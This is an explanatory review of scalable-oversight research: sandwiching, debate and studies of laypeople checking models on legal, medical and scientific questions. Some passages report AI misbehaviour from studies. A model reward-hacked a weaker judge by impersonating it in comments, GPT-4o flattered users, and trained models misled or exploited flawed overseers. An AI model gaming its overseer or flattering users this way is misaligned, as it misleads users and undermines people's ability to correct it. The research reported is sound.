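# Where language models already outperform the people who check them, and whether oversight can be tested there

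## What it means for a model to outperform its overseer

A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions, write programs and construct arguments. Developers shape its behaviour, and users decide whether to rely on it, largely by having people judge its outputs. The overseer is the person who judges the outputs, or a weaker model that stands in for that person. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let overseers judge models more capable than themselves.

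Oversight researchers at first had to simulate a model outperforming its overseers, because no model was broadly better than the people supervising it. In some kinds of work, the simulation may now be unnecessary. Current models often review code, write olympiad proofs, answer specialised legal, medical and scientific questions, and referee research papers better than the people who would ordinarily check them. It is an open question whether these fields make realistic tests of oversight methods, and whether such a test needs a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) or only a model that is better than the available overseers.

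### Why people judge model outputs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used training method, people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) traces other safety measures, including filtering training data, back to human judgement as well. After release, the overseer is often one user deciding whether to accept an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to consultancy, an experimental set-up in which one model argues for one answer and the overseer accepts or rejects it.

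Training of this kind rewards whatever the overseer approves of, which is not always what is correct or good. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback in a training process that draws on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

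Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) produced and measured a similar failure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using rewards from a fixed, weaker judge model and withholding the true answers for scoring. The trained model started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy peaked and fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less. One cause was that the model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, which it did about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training.

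The evidence with human judges is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing without making answers correct more often. On programming problems, the human evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that, in the reading-comprehension half, the reward model was never given the story. The model being trained received so little of it that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. When they re-ran one setting with this fixed and a newer model, training raised accuracy to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for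 human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the 2024 experiment can no longer establish how strongly ordinary RLHF brings out that incentive.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The phrase "scalable oversight" has had two meanings, both described in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used it for the supervision of "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Most experiments since have used the later meaning.

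If nobody can tell whether the model's answer is right, such experiments can't show whether the oversight worked. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without any help from the experts, who only evaluate the result afterwards. In one suggested project, people who cannot program would train a model to write code, aiming to match a model that software engineers had trained.

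Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust their approach to the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and then experts check whether that confidence was justified. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the inner loop. The aim is a method that works the first time in the inner loop, since experts could not be relied on to catch mistakes if the model were better than all of them. Their own trial, in which laypeople answered exam and reading questions by chatting with a model, relaxed this design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts.

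### Three different gaps

A model can outperform its overseer by giving better answers, by finding errors better, or by producing more than the overseer can read. Writers on oversight often don't distinguish between these, but a result about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

Cotra's examples distinguish the ability to produce an answer from the ability to find errors in one. In a 2020 OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, the trained model wrote better summaries than the original posters had, but the hired raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one. They could therefore supervise the model even if they could not write such good summaries themselves. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program, probably makes moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good, so a player asked to approve its moves one at a time would find supervision much harder.

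*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles and tested whether a critic, played by the stronger model, helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a form of debate, a family of methods in which models argue opposing sides before an overseer. The stronger model solved more problems than the judge in all five pairings, but the critic helped in only three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The size of the stronger model's lead in solving problems did not predict whether the critic helped. A pairing with a lead of 8.5 percentage points benefited, while one with a lead of 13.2 points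 did not. Five pairings is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that these two features explain when a critic helps. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer from a model's higher test score that it will be useful for checking answers.

Volume is a separate problem because even a competent overseer can be given more output than they can review. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that works outside its reviewer's expertise from one that works faster than anyone can review. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* gives the example of a draft law, where a reviewer has to consider how each part interacts with the others, so the effort may grow with the square of the law's length or faster. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on extending human oversight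 to large volumes of model output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. Sandwiching experiments with short questions do not test whether oversight can handle such volumes.

### Which overseer, and where the gap comes from

"Better than people" also needs a reference group. Cotra used "superhuman" to mean better than some salient large group in a given context, such as the crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, not better than everyone alive. For everyday supervision, the relevant comparison is with the typical crowd worker, paid contractor or practising professional who would ordinarily do the checking. The best expert alive matters instead as a possible source of correct answers.

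Whether a model outperforms its overseer can depend on who the overseer is. Bowman and colleagues hired five participants for each of two tasks, and in each group one person working unaided far outscored the rest, with 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the reading questions. These two people also outscored the model. The researchers excluded them from the results because a sandwiching experiment needs overseers who lack something the model has. They acknowledged that the exclusion makes it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

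The gap between a model and its overseer can also be either constructed or natural. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which an educated adult can answer after 15 to 30 minutes of reading. Participants had five minutes, so the experimenters constructed the gap by withholding time, as others have by hiding the text. The gap on the exam questions was natural, because many of them call for specialist knowledge and the model knew things that the participants did not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also relied on a difference in ability, with lay judges assessing arguments by the model Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The distinction can blur. Participants in the exam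 experiment could not search the web when they worked unaided, and doing so would presumably have closed some of the gap.

Constructed gaps are convenient because experimenters know exactly what the overseer lacks and can restore it to get the correct answer. But they may reward the wrong skill. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helps less once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from the debaters supplying evidence rather than from the judge evaluating it better. Quoting a missing passage can't close a gap in mathematical or medical understanding.

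### When checking beats accepting

An overseer can always accept every answer from a model that outperforms them. We can calculate whether checking the answers gives better results than accepting them all.

Take questions with two possible answers, and a model that picks the right one with probability p. The overseer either accepts the model's answer or rejects it in favour of the other. Let a be the share of the model's right answers that the overseer accepts, and c the share of its wrong answers that the overseer rejects, which is the catch rate. The final answer is right if the model was right and the overseer accepted, or if the model was wrong and the overseer switched:

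final accuracy = pa + (1 − p)c

An overseer who accepts everything has a = 1 and c = 0, and scores p. That score is the deference baseline. Checking beats it when pa + (1 − p)c > p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)c > p(1 − a)

On the left are the errors the overseer catches, and on the right the good answers the overseer spoils through false alarms. Suppose p = 0.75 and the overseer wrongly rejects 10% of right answers. Out of 1,000 questions the model gets 750 right, and the overseer spoils 75 of them. The model gets 250 wrong, so the overseer has to catch more than 75 of those, or more than 30%, to be of any use. The requirement climbs steeply as the model improves:

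| Model accuracy (p) | Catch rate needed if the overseer wrongly rejects 10% of right answers |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | more than 15% |
| 0.75 | more than 30% |
| 0.90 | more than 90% |
| 0.95 | no catch rate is high enough |

At p = 0.95 even an overseer who caught every single error would have to keep false alarms below about 5.3% of right answers.

Comparing assisted people with unassisted people, as oversight studies often do, can therefore fail to show whether people improve on the model working alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms for human reviewers. CriticGPT outperformed individual humans, but teams of humans working with it did no better than the model alone.

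Shi and colleagues measured how often human raters corrected a model's errors and how often they spoiled its right answers, using 3,957 safety-related items. The raters gave their own answers instead of accepting or rejecting the model's. Committees of three unaided raters were right where the model, Claude Sonnet, was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Replacing Sonnet's answers with the committees' would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. To match Sonnet's accuracy while spoiling that many right answers, the committees needed to correct about 45% of its errors, but they corrected 36.7%. Other raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. They spoiled fewer right answers but corrected only 20.6% of the errors, so their overall accuracy was close to that of the unaided committees (61.7% against 62.5%). Shi and colleagues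 caution that the comparison is observational, but it shows how stable overall accuracy can hide the fact that overseers have mostly begun to agree with the model.

The inequality assumes that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, but a referee who rejects a faulty proof still has no proof. It also counts both kinds of mistake equally. Elasky and colleagues argue that in training, accepting a wrong answer is worse, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Deferring to the model isn't an option in training, because an overseer who approves everything provides no training signal. For a user deciding whether to act on an answer, deferring is the baseline that checking has to beat.

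### What a testbed needs

A domain is useful for testing oversight if it has a measured gap between the model and its overseer, a reference standard, enough natural errors, some incentive for the model to win approval, and a model that other researchers can run and train.

Measuring the gap between a model and its overseer requires testing both on the same task. Kenton and colleagues had their judge solve the mathematics problems itself, and it got 66.7% of the held-out ones right. Carro and colleagues instead inferred the gap from public benchmark rankings, which they describe as a limited measure.

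Experimenters score both the model and its overseer against a reference standard, a more reliable check such as an expert verdict, an answer key or a later event. The standard's error rate has to be well below the model's. Shi and colleagues required labels that were at least 90% accurate, which is enough to score a model that is right 65% of the time, but if the model is right 95% of the time, many of its apparent errors could be errors in the labels. The overseer also must not have access to the standard. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question, and conceded that this removed one of the main difficulties, knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. Where no expert is better than the model, Cotra suggested using later events as the standard, for instance by comparing a stock-picking model's choices with what prices did over the following year.

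As models improve, they make fewer natural errors on which to test oversight. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They often excluded datasets because performance was already near the ceiling. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about ten errors in 200 questions, and with ten errors, the catch rate can be estimated only to within about 30 percentage points either way. Experimenters can handicap the model to get more errors, but then they have again constructed part of the gap.

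An overseer faces an easy test when the model has nothing to gain from fooling it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness* shows how much such an incentive can matter, using a simplified version of the word game Codenames with short programs as overseers. One overseer ignored two of the four words that a clue was supposed to avoid. A model trained for its approval gave clues with an average true score of 2.78, but the overseer scored them at 4.22. When training also rewarded the model for outputs that a flawless overseer would mark down, the true score fell by more than a third, to 1.73, while the flawed overseer's score fell only to 4.00.

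Researchers need access to a study's code, data and models to repeat or correct it. Chandna and colleagues could find the faults in the 2024 study because its code was public and it used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Even so, each of their runs took eight high-end processors about three days. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary dataset and training algorithm, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. Shi and colleagues used a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for the part of their study that required access to a model's internal workings, because such access is unavailable for most frontier models. When only a frontier model outperforms its overseers, researchers may therefore have to choose between a model with that advantage and one they can train.

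## Legal and medical questions answered by laypeople with a model's help

When someone asks a chatbot about a contract or a symptom, the overseer is usually the person who asked, and many people don't check the answer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who turned to ChatGPT and similar systems for legal advice, presents evidence that people mostly act on such advice without verifying it. Researchers have also tested whether laypeople who check a model that knows more law or medicine than they do end up more accurate than the model alone.

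### The 2022 experiment

The earliest of these trials had an encouraging result. Bowman and colleagues gave laypeople two sets of multiple-choice questions and a chat window to a 52-billion-parameter dialogue model. One set was MMLU, drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional courses. The other was the QuALITY reading questions, with their five-minute limit. The researchers gave participants only general instructions for using the model. Participants could reset the conversation to clear the model's record of its earlier answers and ask again. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

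| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Reading questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four participants' combined vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times and answered from the version that a reward model scored highest. Participants chatting with the model scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks. According to their notes, they asked for individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer, put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation between attempts to see whether the model contradicted itself. They learned to trust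 its factual statements more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

The participants' confidence was less reliable. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues reported that participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they could not check it. The researchers did not think the method was ready for high-stakes use.

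### Why the pairs did so well

The exam result is a poor guide to overseeing a superior model because the model, asked directly, was exactly as accurate as the participants, at 57%. A person can still gain a lot from an equally accurate model if the two get different questions right. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 82% of questions (1 − 0.428²), so a person who was good at choosing between the two answers could reach 75% without ever finding a flaw in the model's reasoning.

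*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that cross-examining the model was what helped, using the 2022 conversations and a replication dataset the same team had collected. If it was, longer conversations might be expected to end in better answers, but on the exam questions they ended in worse ones. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In the replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

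Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and it stops working as models learn more. The evidence that participants did this is indirect, because people presumably also talk for longer about questions they find hard, and that alone would link long conversations to wrong answers. The link is also missing from the reading questions, where participants seem to have contributed something else, such as searching the story for a quotation the model had supplied. Still, the reanalysis shows that the 2022 exam result is not good evidence that laypeople can spot a model's mistakes.

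### Questions the participants could not answer

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language that almost nobody speaks. They took the legal and medical questions from exam-preparation and surgical textbooks and cut each down to one right and one wrong option. For Lojban, participants had to tell a grammatical sentence from a scrambled one, with a parsing program as the reference standard. The researchers selected questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, was right on exactly three quarters of them in each subject.

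The 192 participants, recruited through the crowd-work site Prolific, each answered four questions, one from each subject. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They first gave their own answer as a probability, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without access to the web, and then revised the probability. The instructions included techniques that had seemed useful in 2022, such as resets and true-or-false questions. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question.

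Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with the model's help. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that it would exceed the 75% the model scored when asked directly, but it was significantly lower. Participants would have done better by simply accepting the model's direct answers.

The published figures are detailed enough to show where the accuracy went. Between them the participants gave 768 answers, and on 192 of these questions the model's direct answer was wrong. Participants got 72 of the 192 right, a catch rate of 37.5%. An overall accuracy of 71% then implies that they were right on about 473 of the 576 questions where the model was right, and so spoiled about 103 good answers, or 18%. In the inequality for when checking beats deferring, the two sides are

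(1 − p)c = 0.25 × 0.375 ≈ 0.09 and p(1 − a) = 0.75 × 0.18 ≈ 0.13

They raised accuracy by about nine points by catching errors, but lowered it by about thirteen by changing good answers to wrong ones. At that rate of false alarms, they would have had to catch about 54% of the model's errors to avoid a net loss in accuracy.

Even 37.5% overstates participants' ability to find errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the chat, so there was no error left to catch. Another 12 were slips, cases where the participant learned nothing useful, or answers that came from prior knowledge or an outside source. In the remaining 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what the model told them, or both. Those 40 are about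 21% of the questions the model had got wrong. Each question had two options, so random guessing would have got about half of them right.

The conversations still gave participants some indication of when to trust the model. On average, they moved towards its answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end up about 82% confident in a right answer and 69% confident in a wrong one.

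### Showing both sides

Half the participants also read two short arguments by the model, one for each option, before they started chatting. This minimal version of debate was meant to make people consider the opposite answer and so counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

Overall accuracy was 73% for people who saw the arguments and 69% for those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the questions the model got wrong, however, those who saw the arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. But an overseer's job is to catch errors, and a method that helped only with errors would have a small effect on overall accuracy when the model is right three times out of four.

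It's less clear that the arguments made people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Readers of both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general (1.07 in log-odds, against 1.60), and the researchers found no significant evidence that they distinguished better between its good and bad answers. They may just have become more sceptical of all of them. That scepticism does little harm when the model is wrong a quarter of the time, but would do more with a better model. Readers of both arguments also stated less accurate probabilities, because confidently deferring to the model scores well when it is usually right.

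Some participants in this study knew they would earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5, prompted to imitate their questioning strategy, improved by ten percentage points on new questions. They did no better than the others, and nobody earned the bonus. One participant came very close, with GPT-3.5 reaching 84.9% when it imitated their strategy. That participant's conversations were unusually long, and Recchia and colleagues think they worked by giving the model more room to reconsider, much as asking it to reason step by step does.

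### Twenty minutes of research

The first study was a harsh test of overseers because it gave them seven minutes with a chatbot and no other source. The second study, by Recchia and colleagues, allowed much more. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task satisfactorily, and paid them $17.50 a question to work through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers reworded the legal and surgical questions so that pasting them into a search engine would not turn up the answers, and domain experts confirmed that each question still had one clear answer.

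For each question, participants first gave a probability unaided. They then read a step-by-step answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and gave a second probability. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a third. One Lojban question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed only in one word, which meant weeping in one and screaming in the other. A layperson could answer this question by looking up both words in an online dictionary.

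One group saw only GPT-4's answer. The other also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that answer, each marked with a priority. This guidance did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers added a $15 bonus for each right answer and changed the instructions. The guidance itself was part of the problem, because experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions for the twelve questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

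Another ten people did the research without seeing any answer from the model. They also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. The standard deviation was 12 points among people working alone and 4 points among those who saw GPT-4's answers without guidance, whose average was within a point of what they would have scored by always accepting its answers. Reading the answer first may have moved both weak and strong researchers closer to the model's own accuracy, though the group working alone was small and not part of the randomised comparison.

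A model with 75% accuracy led laypeople answering from memory or guesswork by about 20 points, but led laypeople with a search engine and 20 minutes by only about two points. Two sources of similar accuracy should do better together than either does alone, unless they make the same mistakes, but here they did not do better together.

### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to participants not using their research as an independent check. After 20 minutes online, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer.

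Two well-documented biases could produce this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias reinforces what a person already believes, and someone who has just read a fluent answer from a system that is usually right already believes that answer. A long answer also contains many claims, most of them true even when the conclusion is false. A participant who looks up three claims and finds them correct may become more confident in the conclusion, even though the mistake was elsewhere. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that professionals are susceptible too, based on 46 doctors assessing skin conditions.

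The growth in confidence does not by itself prove bias. On questions that mislead GPT-4, the web pages that are easiest to find may also support the wrong answer, which would mislead even an unbiased researcher. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with people who researched the same questions without seeing the answer, and ten people are too few for that. Participants also shifted less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research had some value.

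Recchia and colleagues describe an "implicit consultancy" effect, in which overseers who know or can guess what a model has claimed bring that belief to whatever oversight method they use next. If this explanation is right, it applies to more than chatbots. Someone asked to judge whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about its own goals will already know what the model says about them before starting.

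The second study also set a harder baseline for other oversight methods to beat. Many debate experiments compare debate with a consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so an overseer who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. The second study used open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it favours, and an overseer who always agrees scores 75%. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

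### When a pair does worse than its better half

The same shortfall appears in research unrelated to scalable oversight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

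The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). Three tasks in the review came from a single study with one interface and one pool of participants, and two of them illustrate the reversal:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
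|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The figures for the hotel reviews are almost the same as those in Recchia and colleagues' first study, which were 55%, 75% and 71%. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own, because they lack the knowledge to judge well.

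This is awkward for oversight, because a sandwiching experiment requires a model that is better than its overseers, which by design puts it in the group where combinations did worse than the AI alone. Giving people the AI's explanation or its stated confidence, both popular remedies, did not significantly change how the combination compared with the better partner. Combinations did worse than the better partner when people had to choose between fixed options, as they do in nearly all the experiments described here, and did significantly better when people had to produce something open-ended.

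Most of the systems in that review were not language models. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, screen and extract data from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters did not test the AI alone. The human audits of the agents' work were also small, but the findings make it hard to argue that the shortfall was peculiar to older kinds of AI. Having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results, though the analysis cannot show that it caused them.

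### Newer models and lost answers

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is the closest newer counterpart to the 2022 exam experiment. In its main study, 650 crowd workers answered MMLU questions in five subjects, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They received a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. The table gives accuracy for those who could use the model without first attempting the question.

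| Subject | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | Person with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | Person alone (Llama group) | Person with Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 92% | 99% | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| High-school mathematics | 41% | 70% | 85% | 45% | 62% | 64% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% | 40% | 46% | 41% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 46% | 67% | 62% |
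| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% | 79% | 72% | 49% |

People using GPT-4o did significantly worse than the model alone in four of five subjects. The exception was moral scenarios, where the model was no better than they were. People using the weaker model roughly matched it in four subjects and far exceeded it in the fifth, where they were already better than the model without its help. The advantage people had over the model in 2022 had disappeared in the subjects where the newer model was well ahead.

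Whether people appear to improve on the model depends on how the model is tested alone. When Chang and colleagues made GPT-4o reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, it got only 49% of the high-school mathematics questions right, compared with 85% when it could write freely. Against the 49% baseline, the participants' score of 70% would look like a 21-point improvement on the model.

Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant answered wrongly although GPT-4o, given the full question, had been right in all 50 trials. The model had given the participant the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of these losses were not failures of checking. In the rest, it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the participant had asked a different question or left out something essential. The researchers had disabled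 copying and pasting to imitate a person with a question in mind.

Medical questions show the same loss on a larger scale. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a patient's situation and asked which conditions might be responsible and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Given the full text of a scenario, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. A control group using whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches, did better.

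Bean and colleagues found that correct answers were lost at two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had left out symptoms. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Second, users did not adopt many of the correct suggestions they received, and only this loss is a failure of oversight in the sense of judging an output. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those in users' final answers, so users were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

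Expertise may help with the earlier loss too. *LexPilot* (2026) is a benchmark of legal consultation in Chinese civil cases. In its pilot, eight law students and eight students without legal training read the facts of real cases and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 87% of the details that experts considered essential, and the other students included 68%. Laypeople may not know which facts a lawyer or a model would need.

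An experiment on oversight therefore has to separate the two kinds of loss. Recchia and colleagues' second study did this by showing everyone the same answer, so any loss of accuracy had to come from how people judged it. In their first study, participants could press a button to send the model the original question word for word. This reduced the problem, but the model's answers could still vary between conversations.

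### Suitability for testing oversight

Legal and medical exam questions have reliable reference answers from textbook keys and expert review. Participants are easy to recruit because almost anyone is typical of the laypeople who would oversee a model on these questions. The performance gap between the model and its overseers occurs naturally and has been measured directly, though it shrinks a great deal when overseers can search the web.

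Model errors are scarcer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a quarter of the questions wrong because Recchia and colleagues chose questions to produce that error rate, and both models are now several generations old. The second study contained only twelve distinct model errors, each judged by many people, which is a small sample for generalising about the errors people miss. GPT-4o already answered 97% of Chang and colleagues' physics questions correctly, so people who checked its answers could score almost no higher than people who simply accepted them. Repeating these experiments with a current model would require harder questions whose correct answers are known reliably enough to show that the model is wrong.

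None of the models had an incentive to deceive the participants. Participants in the first study caught many errors by noticing contradictions, and Recchia and colleagues point out that this technique would fail against a model whose errors were consistent with each other, or one that had learned to avoid contradicting itself. Training a model to persuade lay judges would test that directly. Researchers could train an open-weight model for this, provided it outperforms laypeople on the chosen questions. Even the small Llama-3.1-8B outscored unaided participants by 16 points in physics and 19 points in high-school mathematics.

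## Scientific claims judged by non-experts

Laypeople who could search the web for twenty minutes came within about two points of GPT-4 on legal, surgical and Lojban questions, so a search engine could close most of the gap there. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 four-option questions designed so that searching would not be enough to answer them. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions.

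### A gap that searching does not close

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts got 34% of the GPQA questions right, while blind guessing would have scored 25%. They had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on the average question. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. The non-experts were specialists in other fields, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, so a physicist might attempt the chemistry questions. A typical chatbot user would presumably do no better than they did.

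Model scores usually refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when GPQA came out. The top score is now 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The company lists the experts' 65% and the non-experts' 34% beside these results, but those scores are for the full set. Choosing the Diamond questions by how people answered them raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts', so no fair human score exists for the subset. The non-experts would still be far behind the models, since most of them were wrong on each question.

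GPQA therefore has a large natural gap that persists even with web access, but models no longer make enough errors on it to test oversight. A model at 96.3% gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, and some of those may be faults in the answer key. An overseer who caught all seven would still lower accuracy if they wrongly rejected 4% of the right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the benchmark from its main index in September because models had saturated it. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* goes further and says the old approach to benchmarks is obsolete. That approach relied partly on human experts outperforming the models, as does sandwiching.

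The non-experts also worked alone, so their 34% score measures how little they knew. It doesn't show whether they could have judged a model's answer or picked the better of two models' arguments. Researchers who studied that with human judges mostly used short stories instead of science.

### Debates about a hidden story

Debate is supposed to help a judge who knows less than the debaters because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. It works if lying is harder than refuting a lie. To test this, researchers needed debaters who knew more than the judge, and for several years they created that gap by restricting the judge's access to a text that the debaters could read.

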